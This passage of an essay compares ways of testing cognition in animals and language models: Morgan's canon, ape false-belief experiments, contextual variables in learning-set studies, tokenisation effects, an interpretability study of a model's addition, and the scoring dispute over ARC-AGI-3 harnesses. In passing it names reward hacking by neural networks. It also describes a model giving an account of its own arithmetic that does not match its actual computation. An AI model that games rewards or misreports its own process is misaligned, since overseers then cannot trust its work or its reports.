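The parameters are numbers that researchers adjust to fit the data. Sober's first-order explanation of the food experiments has six. Each is the chance that a subordinate takes the food if it holds a particular belief. The six beliefs are that there is, or is not, an opaque barrier in front of its rival; that there is, or is not, a transparent barrier there; and that the rival was, or was not, present when the food was put down. His second-order explanation has only two parameters, the chance that the subordinate takes the food if it believes its rival saw the food and the chance if it believes its rival did not.

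The first-order explanation will fit the data better because it has more adjustable parameters, but its penalty is four points larger. To be preferred, it has to make the data more than e⁴ (about 55) times as probable as the "higher" explanation does. The "higher" explanation can therefore be the simpler one.

This refutes the idea that lower-level explanations are always simpler, but it does not show that chimpanzees understand seeing. The number of parameters depends on how the sceptic writes the rules. An explanation in which the chimpanzee follows one broad rule, "take food that has never been in the rival's line of gaze", would also need only two parameters. Sober presents the two explanations as illustrations and doesn't claim that they are the best of their kind.

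### Should the lower explanation win by default?

In *Simple Minds* (Heyes, 2011), the lower process is associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another or that an action brings a reward. Researchers have found it in every major group of vertebrates and in honeybees, snails and flatworms. It also contributes to complex human decisions, so Heyes thinks researchers should consider it whenever an animal does something clever.

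Heyes illustrates this with an experiment in which six chimpanzees chose between coloured tokens. One colour earned banana for the chooser alone, and the other earned banana for a partner too. The chimpanzees favoured the second colour when a partner was present, and the researchers concluded that they were sensitive to others' needs. But the banana came wrapped in noisy paper, and Heyes suggests that chimpanzees that had learned to associate rustling with food might have liked hearing it twice. Her explanation also fits the control trials, in which the preference disappeared when there was no partner to unwrap a second piece.

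This is a good low-level explanation because it can be wrong. If the partner's banana came without paper and the chimpanzees still preferred to share, Heyes's explanation would fail. She does not claim that it is true. She thinks associative learning should be considered but not favored by default, and that researchers should decide between rival explanations by finding where their predictions differ.

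The argument that associative learning should win because it is common has two other weaknesses. If researchers attribute every ambiguous result to associative learning, it will look more common than it is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Also, how common a process is among animals in general may be a poor guide to whether a particular species uses it. Fitzpatrick agrees that reasoning about one's own thoughts is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's brain, but apes are closely related to humans, who certainly have theory of mind.

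Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with evidentialism, a principle he proposed in 2008. Under this principle, researchers should not endorse an explanation, higher or lower, unless the evidence gives them reason to prefer it to the alternative. He argues that a default explanation can also stop research too early. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. During that time, researchers could have accepted a lower explanation, that bees just followed the scent of returning foragers.

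Defenders of the canon can reply that people err towards rich explanations more often than simple ones. In a 1944 experiment, almost everyone who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described them in human terms, for example as fighting or chasing one another. If researchers share this tendency, it seems reasonable to demand more of rich explanations. But training can push scientists towards simple ones. Fitzpatrick points out that psychologists once assumed, without direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Evidentialism is the better rule because it allows for either error and lets a researcher treat a known bias as one more reason to check a result.

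Buckner adds that critics often compare animals with an idealised human. He calls this bias anthropofabulation, a combination of anthropocentrism and confabulation about our own abilities. Chimpanzees respond fairly well to what others see when they are competing, but mostly fail to when they have to cooperate. Daniel Povinelli and other sceptics conclude that chimpanzees lack theory of mind, because a real theory of mind would work across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on this abstract reasoning most of the time.

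This objection is convincing about the standard apes should have to meet. Researchers should compare apes with what people actually do, and no further experiment can settle how reliable an ability must be to count as theory of mind. But a less demanding standard does not help establish which process produced the chimpanzees' choices.

### What apes expect of someone who is wrong

Behaviour-reading is hard to rule out because nobody can see a belief. An ape that works out what its rival believes has to start from something observable, such as where the rival was looking. A sceptic can always propose that the ape predicts the rival's behaviour directly from that observation, without thinking about beliefs. The sceptic can then explain each new success by adding another rule that links what the ape observes to what the rival will do.

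False beliefs make a stricter test than the food contests, because the ape has to expect someone to act on something the ape knows is untrue. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans short films while a camera tracked their eyes. In one, a figure in an ape costume stole a stone from a man and hid it in one of two boxes while the man watched. When the man was out of sight, the thief took the stone away. The man then came back and approached the boxes. The film had two versions, so the apes could not succeed by always looking at the first or the last hiding place.

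Of the 22 apes that looked at either box before the man reached for one, 17 looked first at the box where he should have expected the stone to be. Guessing would produce a result at least this lopsided about 2% of the time. In a similar experiment with haystacks, 20 of 30 apes looked first at the right place. This is weaker evidence, because guessing would produce a result at least that lopsided about 10% of the time.

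Heyes proposed that the colours and movements in the films guided the apes' attention and memory, and suggested replacing the people with inanimate objects. When Krupenye and colleagues did this in 2017, the apes showed no significant preference for the correct place. But they also made far fewer anticipatory looks of any kind, so they may just have had no expectations about moving shapes.

This control did not rule out a rule about behaviour, such as "people search where they last saw the thing". To test that, Kano and colleagues (2019) gave each ape experience with one of two new barriers that looked the same from a distance. One was opaque, and the other was see-through from close up. All the apes then watched a film in which an actor went behind such a barrier while someone moved an object and took it away. Only the apes that had experienced the opaque barrier expected the actor to search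 in the object's old place.

Both groups of apes saw the same events on the screen, and neither had watched anyone else behind this barrier, so they could not have learned how people behave there. The groups differed only in what they had been able to see through the barrier themselves. The apes apparently used that experience to work out what the actor could see.

This is much better evidence against simple behaviour rules than another success with new props would have been. A sceptic can still say that the apes learned whether the barrier blocks a line of gaze and then applied a general rule about lines of gaze. However, a rule that covers what someone could see, when they last saw it and where they will therefore search is close to an understanding of belief. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what should count as theory of mind, as Buckner describes.

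The results also warrant caution because apes had failed earlier false-belief tests that required a choice, and tests based on anticipatory looking have often failed to replicate in people. The evidence moderately favours the view that apes keep track of what others have seen. Tests with a few films cannot show whether apes use this ability in many kinds of situation.

### What "lower" could mean for a machine

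In *Position*, Rane and colleagues recommend that people who evaluate language models follow Morgan's canon. They take it to mean that researchers should consider the simplest explanation for a behavior, such as instinct or learned association, before attributing it to reasoning. Language models have no instincts or evolutionary ancestors, so evaluators need another way to decide which explanations are simpler.

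Some common simple explanations are compatible with rich ones. "It only predicts the next word" describes what a model's basic training rewards, and "it only multiplies numbers" describes the operations its computer carries out. Both are true whether or not the model reasons, just as a chimpanzee's nerve cells fire whether or not it understands what seeing is.

Memorising answers, rather than having a method for finding them, is a more useful candidate for the lower explanation, though it is not simpler in every sense. A table of all the sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while the procedure children learn at school fits on a card. The table counts as the lower explanation only because it cannot give any sum it does not contain.

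One of Morgan's premises has a rough equivalent in machine learning. Training changes a network in ways that reduce its errors, so it does little to produce a general method when a narrow one already gets every answer right. This is why the networks that Geerts and colleagues trained only on neighbouring pairs just learned to copy labels. A tester who knows that training never required a general method therefore has a specific reason to suspect a narrow one, but outsiders seldom know what a large commercial model's training required.

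### When "only matching patterns" is a hypothesis

People often say that language models are only matching patterns. This can be a scientific explanation of a model's success, provided they specify which patterns and what should happen when those patterns are missing.

Mitchell describes a good example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text should make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task is equally hard. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. Someone who applied the cipher letter by letter would not show this gap. When the same group tested o1, a reasoning model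 from 2024, it did much better overall, but it still did better when the answer was likely.

Mitchell's own group looked for unintended patterns in a different way. They gave o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles from ConceptARC, a simplified relative of the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. The models received each colour as a number. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the other rules used features that people never saw, such as the size of the numbers that stood for colours. An easy test would be to assign the numbers to different colours, which should change a model's answers if it depends on them.

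Other versions of the claim that models only match patterns fit any result. When a model fails, someone can say it had no pattern to match, and when it succeeds, they can say the pattern must have been in its training data. If "pattern" can include the rules of arithmetic or logic, pattern matching is no longer an alternative to reasoning. Sceptics about apes' abilities have the same problem when they add a new behaviour rule to their explanation after each experiment. Fitzpatrick uses the term "armchair denialism" for treating the mere possibility of a lower explanation as evidence that it is true.

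The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is strong evidence against the specific claim that models only retrieve answers from their training text, since no text contained the proof. The proof doesn't count against the unlimited version of that claim, because no possible result would.

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of AI also compare machines with an inflated picture of people. He considers four complaints about deep neural networks, which include language models. Critics say that these networks need too much data, that small changes to an image can fool them, that nobody can interpret them, and that they find ways to earn a reward without learning the intended task (reward hacking). The complaint about data applies to AlphaGo, which trained on more than 100 million games of Go against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not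 have played more than 50,000 in his life.

Buckner replies that people learn from more examples than common sense supposes, that their decisions are also opaque, and that they are notorious reward hackers themselves. If so, these faults do not show that networks work unlike human minds. The faults still matter in practice, because an employer may need to know whether a model will take shortcuts even if employees take them too. Buckner also deliberately leaves aside language and whether networks can transfer what they learn to radically different tasks. His argument removes some bad reasons for denying that AI is general, but it does not provide evidence that AI is general.

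### Looking inside the model

Animal researchers can record from some of a subject's nerve cells or study the effects of brain damage, but they cannot inspect the whole brain or undo what they did to it. Researchers with access to a language model's network can record every internal value, change some of them, rerun the same question and then restore the originals. They can therefore check whether a process they have inferred actually produces the answer. Russin and colleagues did this by erasing Qwen3-32B's information about rank.

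*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, gives a simple example by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers first trained a second, more interpretable network to imitate the model's internal steps, which let them identify components with recognisable roles. They then mapped how these components influenced one another, and tested such maps by suppressing or activating components in the original model.

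The model used two routes at once to add the numbers. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out only its last digit, using a component that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum must end in 5. Combining the two results gives the answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for instance, it must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts written by people. That method gives the right answer, but the explanation doesn't describe what the model did.

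This weakens Mitchell's inference in the ConceptARC study that the rules models stated are evidence of how they worked. Mitchell drew it because the rules almost always matched the grids the models produced. But the school method also matches the answer 95. A matching explanation shows that a model can describe its output. Testing whether the model used the method it describes requires examining its internal computation.

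The addition study also shows why "memorised or reasoned" can be a false choice. The model seems to have memorised facts about last digits. There are only 100 pairs of digits, but they determine the last digits of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The model can combine these facts with an estimate of the total to answer sums it has never seen. People who know their addition tables by heart also combine memorised facts, although they do it differently.

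The most informative finding about generality is that the component for 6 and 9 was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic, such as a journal reference where the model had to predict a year from a volume number. Correct answers alone could not have shown that the two tasks shared a component. In the imaginary machine with a thousand separate routines, the two tasks would not share one.

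That is direct evidence of a common cause, but only for a very small family of tasks. It doesn't show that addition shares anything with giving legal advice or following a story. The researchers reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a small model from 2024 that did these sums without step-by-step reasoning, so newer models may add differently.

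Researchers could apply the same approach to the question that has proved hard to answer with apes. In Sober's second-order explanation, many different circumstances lead to one internal state, "the rival did not see the food", and that state leads to the action. In the first-order explanation, each circumstance leads to the action by its own path. With a language model, researchers can look for a single state that represents what a character believes across stories about barriers, lies and misread letters. They can then change that state and check whether the model's predictions about the character change in all of these stories. If they do, the model tracks beliefs in some general way, at least in stories. If each kind of story has a separate path, the model's success on one kind will not reliably predict its success on another.

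## When failing a test does not show a missing ability

Great apes failed false-belief tests that required them to choose something, but later did fairly well when researchers only recorded where they looked. The apes may have understood too little about beliefs to act on it, or the earlier tests may have demanded something else that they could not do. Psychologists treat this as a question of competence (having an ability) versus performance (showing it in a particular test), a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky made well known in the 1960s. For example, people make grammatical mistakes when they are tired, even though they still know the grammar of their language.

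A contextual variable is a feature of the subject or the setting that changes scores without changing the ability tested. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed the idea in 1965 when discussing fish that had done badly at reversal learning, in which the right and wrong choices repeatedly swap places. He thought the fish might have done badly because of the task's demands on their senses or muscles, how hungry they were, or how much they wanted the reward. Michael Colombo and Damian Scarf quote him in their 2020 review, *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*

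To pass a test, a subject usually needs both the ability being tested and whatever else the test requires. If it knows the answer 90% of the time but meets the other demands only half the time, it will score about 45%, ignoring lucky guesses. A subject that knows much less but always meets the other demands could get the same score.

### Learning sets

In 1949, Harry Harlow published an experiment in which rhesus monkeys solved more than 300 similar problems. Each problem used two new objects, one of which always covered a piece of food. The monkey could only guess on the first trial, but it could tell from the result which object was right, so a monkey that understood this kind of problem would make no mistakes from the second trial on. At first the monkeys' second choices were little better than guesses, but by the end about 97% were correct. Harlow said the monkeys had formed a learning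 set, meaning they had learned how to learn.

The second trial seemed ideal for comparing species, because each problem used new objects and nobody had to measure how long an animal took to learn a particular pair. By the mid-1960s, researchers had enough results to plot several species' curves on one graph. Rhesus monkeys were at the top, followed by South American monkeys and then cats. Rats and squirrels were near the bottom, barely above chance after hundreds of problems. The order looked like a scale of intelligence, and it roughly matched how closely each animal was related to humans.

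But the animals had to tell the objects apart by sight, and rats see poorly and depend heavily on smell. In 1974, Burton Slotnick and Howard Katz gave rats pairs of odours, and they soon learned new problems with very few errors. Bottlenose dolphins had also done badly on visual problems, but when Louis Herman and William Arbeit used sounds in 1973, a dolphin did about as well on the second trial as rhesus monkeys did with objects.

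The new experiments removed the reason for the earlier ranking of rats, dolphins and monkeys by how well they learn to learn, but they do not prove that the species are equally good at it. The rats in particular had a different apparatus and procedure from Harlow's monkeys, so their scores cannot be compared directly. The experiments also showed that giving every species the same test can be unfair, because a test suited to a monkey's eyesight puts a rat at a disadvantage.

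### Macphail's null hypothesis

The British psychologist Euan Macphail thought other rankings would fail too. In a 1982 book and later papers, he reviewed experiments on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He concluded that "there are no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates", except for humans, whom he set apart because of language. This was a null hypothesis, a starting assumption that researchers should keep until evidence refutes it. To refute it, they would have to find a difference between two species that no contextual variable could explain, and Macphail did not think anyone had.

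Most of the commentaries published with his 1987 article were negative. Colombo and Scarf quote one that called the hypothesis an "epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". In another, George Barlow objected that without an agreed definition of intelligence, nobody could say whether species differed in it. Colombo and Scarf accept this criticism and prefer to compare specific abilities, such as matching.

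A more basic objection is that the hypothesis may be untestable. Whenever a species fails a test, a defender can suggest that it was not hungry enough, then that it disliked the food, then that the lights were too bright. Macphail himself recognised this problem, writing that there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables".

Bitterman had already proposed a partial solution, which he called control by systematic variation. Researchers cannot make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, because there is no common scale of hunger, but they can test fish at many levels of hunger. If the fish fail at all of them, hunger is not a good explanation, and the researchers can then vary the reward or the apparatus. Experiments on goldfish showed why such variation is useful. Unlike rats, Bitterman's early goldfish did not get faster at reversals with practice, but goldfish in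 later experiments, some from his own laboratory, improved under other training conditions.

Systematic variation can rule out explanations one at a time, but not all of them. Five variables with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and a laboratory will never test fish in every one. Varying the conditions also increases the risk of a false success. If a species lacks an ability and a researcher tries 20 versions of the test, each with a 5% chance of a false success, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will seem to work. A success that comes after many adjustments therefore needs to be repeated with new subjects.

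Colombo and Scarf narrow the list of excuses by asking how plausible each one is. Few people would blame a difference between two species on slightly larger pictures, but an apparatus that keeps an animal from seeing the pictures properly is a serious problem. Their own work with pigeons shows how to test such an explanation. In 2003, Colombo's group required pigeons to peck the sample 20 times, which had worked in Wright's experiment, but the birds still failed with new pictures. The group noticed that it had used two training pictures where Wright had used three, so its birds had only four displays to memorise instead of 12. When the group trained other pigeons with three pictures, those birds transferred very well to new ones.

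The pigeons' scores were then indistinguishable from those of monkeys in a similar experiment. Both succeeded when the new items were a colour and a shape, and failed when they were two shapes. The shared failure is better evidence than the success alone, since the extra pecks and pictures might have raised the pigeons' scores for some unrelated reason.

But monkeys did this after training with two pictures and a single response to the sample. Colombo and Scarf conclude that Macphail was right about qualitative differences and wrong about quantitative ones. They think species differ mainly in how much a researcher has to adjust the conditions before an ability appears. Their evidence comes mostly from apes, monkeys, rats and birds, so it is too early to extend their conclusion to all vertebrates.

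Their revision is more useful than the original hypothesis because it makes the conditions part of the result. A pigeon that matches only after 20 pecks has the ability, but will show it in fewer situations than a monkey will. Judging how general an ability is requires knowing both whether an animal has it and under what conditions the animal shows it.

### Dogs, containers and transparent cylinders

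Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when out of sight. In a common test of this, called invisible displacement, the experimenter puts a reward in a small container while a dog watches, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. A dog that follows what has happened should look behind the screen. Dogs often failed to, and early researchers concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects.

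Voudouris and colleagues explain that the dogs were distracted by the container and tracked it instead of the reward. In 2014, Corsin Müller and colleagues found that a container worsened dogs' performance even in visible displacement, when the dogs could see the reward move. Since that movement was not hidden, the extra errors could not come from a failure to imagine it. This finding alone does not show that dogs can follow a hidden movement. The evidence for object permanence in dogs comes from later studies that used several other measures.

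A much larger comparison, published in 2014 by Evan MacLean and many colleagues, had a similar weakness. It tested self-control in 36 species. In one of the two tasks, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenters then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to go to the open end as before instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. National Geographic's *This is How You Study The Evolution of Animal Intelligence* reports that species with larger brains did better, and that absolute brain size mattered more than size relative to the body. The team found no link between performance and group size, which surprised MacLean because a popular theory holds that primate intelligence evolved to manage life in groups.

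An animal that bumps into the transparent cylinder may lack self-control, or it may never have encountered a solid object it could see through. Jayden van Horik's group tested the second possibility in pheasants in 2018 and found that birds with experience of one kind of transparent obstacle did better on another kind. The more persistent birds also made more mistakes, so part of the score may have reflected how much they wanted the food.

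This does not refute the relationship with brain size. Experience could explain the relationship only if large-brained species had generally had more contact with transparent objects. That is possible, since many zoo apes live behind glass, but unproven. A 2016 study by Can Kabadayi and colleagues is more direct evidence against the relationship. Ravens, jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did about as well as great apes, although their brains are far smaller. A fairer comparison would first let every species get used to transparent walls with no food behind them, so that the animals learned about the material without practising the test.

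### Hidden demands on language models

For a language model, the nearest thing to a rat's eyesight is the form in which it receives the question. Models do not read individual characters. A program first divides the text into tokens, which are chunks of one or more characters, and the model treats each token as a single symbol. Voudouris and colleagues describe how this makes arithmetic harder. If the program cuts long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, the sum 9876543 + 1234567 = 11111110 becomes

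987|654|3 + 123|456|7 = 111|111|10

The last group has one digit in the numbers being added but two in the answer, so the columns do not line up. In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numbers written with commas, such as 9,876,543, which made the groups start from the right. The models became much more accurate, though the commas add no information about the sum. By July 2026, a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved open problems in mathematics such as the cycle double cover conjecture, so it would have been wrong to treat the earlier errors as a permanent limit on what language models can do with numbers.

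Images were a similar obstacle. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that as of late 2025 no model had done well on the original ARC puzzles when they were given as pictures, while several did well when each colour was given as a number. The change was reasonable, but her group found with ConceptARC that some models then based their rules on the size of those numbers. A new format can remove one problem and introduce a new cue.

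A test can also require skills that have little to do with the ability it is meant to measure. In 2024, Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared more and less demanding versions of the same tests. For instance, a researcher can test whether a model knows that a sentence is ungrammatical by asking it, or by checking whether it gives the sentence a lower probability than a grammatical version of it. Asking is more demanding because the model has to understand the question as well as the grammar. Models did worse on the demanding versions, and the gap was largest for small models with less training. Comparing models of different sizes only by their written answers can therefore exaggerate how much they differ in knowledge. The leading models of 2026 seldom have trouble with simple instructions, so this gap probably matters much less for them.

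Comparisons with people are also unfair if the people get better instructions. Andrew Lampinen examined a claim that language models handle nested sentences less reliably than people. In a nested sentence such as "The keys that the man near the doors carries are heavy", the reader has to connect "are" with "keys" despite the words between them. The people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, containing much less than the people's training, they did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started at chance on the hardest sentences.

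In a 2020 article on competence and performance in machines, Chaz Firestone discusses images that fool computer vision, including patterns that look like noise to people but that a network labels as a particular object. A person can call such a pattern noise, but the network has to pick from a fixed list of objects. In an earlier study, Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people some of these images along with a choice of labels, and the people tended to pick the same label as the network. Part of the apparent difference arose because only people could answer "none of these", though this does not mean that networks see as people do.

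### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The disagreement over ARC-AGI-3 involves most of these problems. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each environment as a turn-based game played without instructions on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The foundation tested every game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two completed all its levels.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

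The score for a completed level depends on how many actions the player needed:

level score = (human baseline ÷ player's actions)²

The baseline is the number of actions a fairly typical person took, among those who completed the level. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. A cap keeps very short solutions from distorting the total, and later levels count for more.

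In March 2026, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The strict formula cannot explain scores this low, so the models were mostly failing to play the games. A model that finished every level with five times the baseline number of actions would score 4%. A model that matched the baseline on the first of five levels, and then got stuck in every game, would score 6.7%, because the first level counts for one fifteenth of the game.

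A harness is the software that presents the task to a model, controls what it remembers and carries out its actions. ARC Prize had run the models with a minimal harness. It excluded special harnesses because of the results outside researchers got after building some around three of the public games. In a version of one other game, a harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could take in the grid as text, which rules out one contextual variable as an explanation for its failure. The second shows that the researchers had put knowledge into the harness that was useful only in certain games. ARC Prize also released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying a human's actions.

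OpenAI found a different problem with the minimal harness in July. Its models reason privately before each reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wants its models to score well, but it made a specific claim about what was wrong and tested it. It also did not design the two settings for these games, since it uses both in its ordinary products.

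According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both kinds of score. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two set-ups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called the provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long records.

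| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

This is the systematic variation Bitterman recommended, applied to two variables at once. The amount of reasoning made a difference of 45 percentage points when Astra had to rely on its notes, but hardly mattered when it could keep its reasoning. Astra could evidently work out almost all the games, and the standard scores mainly reflect how well it could do so while losing most of its train of thought.

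As with learning sets, the order of the models depends on the test conditions. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with the adapter, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard set-up with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists only one score for Fable, 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, so GPT-6.2 Astra comes first if each model runs as its developer intended.

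The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the adapter's role. The adapter contains no information about the games, so it could not have supplied the solutions. It also doesn't explain most of the progress since March. On the standard set-up alone, OpenAI's models went from 0.2% with GPT-5.4 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra and 70.3% with GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the prompt had been reworded in the meantime to invite models to carry notes forward, but Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that GPT-6 Astra scored with the adapter would combine the effects of a better model and a better set-up.

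The adapted score is the better measure of whether GPT-6.2 Astra can work out unfamiliar games of this kind, because people also remember why they made their last move, and nobody would test them in a way that made them forget. The standard score is better for predicting how the model will do in software that its developer did not design, and ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. The gap of about 30 points between the two scores shows how much the test conditions affected the model's performance, as the 20 pecks did for the pigeon.

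Neither score shows how much the model had practised on similar games. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 on an earlier kind of ARC puzzle, the model's reasoning matched the numbers to their usual colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. This suggests that the model had already seen similar puzzles. A fair set-up makes a failure easier to interpret, but it does not rule out familiarity as the reason for a success.

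### A rule for accommodations

A change to a test is a fair accommodation if a subject that lacks the tested ability would still fail. If such a subject could now pass, the change is a rescue, because the help has become part of the solution.

| Change | Ability in question | Could a subject without it now pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Odours for rats | Learning how a kind of problem works | No |
| Commas in long numbers | Addition | No |
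| A replay of human moves | Working out a new game | Yes |
| A harness built around certain games | Working out a new game | Yes, in games like those |
| Preserved reasoning | Working out a new game | No |
| Preserved reasoning | Choosing what to remember | Yes, in part |

The last two rows concern the same change, but their answers differ because they concern different claims. The 2026 paper lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning as the abilities ARC-AGI-3 tests. Faisal reports that the organisers now include memory. If the claim is that a model can manage its own memory, the adapter does part of that task for the model.

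Tools raise the same question. In another set-up, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote its own map readers and route planners for each game. It could not have written a planner for a game it did not understand, so letting it run code is a fair accommodation when testing whether it can solve the games. But this makes a comparison with the human testers unfair because, as ARC Prize points out, they had no such tools.

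Testers can often check the rule by experiment. They can give the same help to a much weaker model or to a program that moves at random, and they can try the help on games its designers never saw. If the weak player improves as much as the strong one, or if the help works only on games its designers knew, the help probably supplies the solutions.

The rule also limits how long people can keep excusing failures. Someone who blames a failure on a contextual variable should name the variable, change it and predict that the score will rise. If the score rises in new subjects or on new items, the original failure was not evidence of a missing ability. If it does not, that excuse should be dropped and the next one treated with more suspicion. With a language model, this may take an afternoon, so an evaluator has little reason to leave an excuse untested.

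## What it takes to call a capability humanlike

In a ConceptARC puzzle, the solver sees how a few coloured grids change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The 480 puzzles test 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the puzzles to three AI models and compared their answers with people's. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 76% when given the grids as text, and people solved 73% on their first attempt. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), GPT-4 solved 25%.

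However, o3 and the people tended to fail on different puzzles. In the "clean up" group, where the solver has to remove stray cells from a pattern, people solved 89% and o3 solved 47%. In the "count" group, o3 solved 80% and people solved 61%. Each group has only 30 puzzles, so the second gap may be partly due to chance, but the first is too large to be explained that way. Beger and colleagues point out that counting puzzles often have small answers, while in clean-up puzzles the solver has to reproduce most of the original grid. People used an editing tool with a copy button, which probably spared them that work.

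Calling a capability humanlike can mean that a system gets the same scores as people, that it makes the same errors and has the same limits, or that its abilities are organised in the same way. On ConceptARC, o3 matched people's scores but not their errors. A system could also make the same errors without having the same organisation. Suppose the builder of the imaginary machine with a thousand separate routines adjusts each routine to make exactly the mistakes a particular woman makes. The machine's answers will match hers on every task. But a bad night's sleep would lower her scores on many tasks at once, and nothing similar could happen to the machine, because its routines share no part that could weaken.

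### Chimpanzees and two-year-olds

The best-known comparison of how abilities are organised in two species grew out of a study that compared test scores. In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested whether humans' advantage over other apes comes mainly from special skills for taking part in a culture and learning from its members. They gave the same test battery to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* explains that three of the battery's six scales cover the physical world (space, quantity and causality) and three cover the social world (social learning, communication and theory of mind). In one task, the subject can learn by imitation to shake a reward out of a tube. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports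 that the children did better than both ape species on most social tasks but not on the physical ones.

Three years later, Herrmann's group looked at differences between individuals. *The Structure of Individual Differences* (2010) reports a factor analysis of 15 tasks given to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children. Both species had a similar factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had only one other factor, while the children had two, one physical and one social. So although the two species had similar scores on the physical tasks, those tasks grouped differently with the others.

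The chimpanzee result is uncertain because the number of factors can depend on the analysis, as it did with Hopkins's chimpanzees. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, published in 2026, reports on 48 great apes that took six tasks in ten sessions over a year and a half, and also uses the same apes' results on other tasks. Scores on nonsocial tasks correlated substantially with one another, but scores on social tasks did not correlate with those or with each other. The tests grouped under "social cognition" may therefore not measure a single ability.

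Even a large study can fail to establish how executive functions are structured. *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* describes nine tasks designed to measure three of these functions: updating working memory, inhibiting a response and shifting attention. The researchers tested 185 children and 55 chimpanzees but could not tell whether one, two or three factors fitted the data best.

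A battery designed for one kind of subject may also reveal nothing about another. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes how researchers adapted the primate battery for 37 parrots of four species. The birds often performed at chance, although the same species had done better in earlier studies. If most scores come from guessing, they have no structure for factor analysis to find, however well organised the parrots' abilities are.

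### Human categories as a scale for machines

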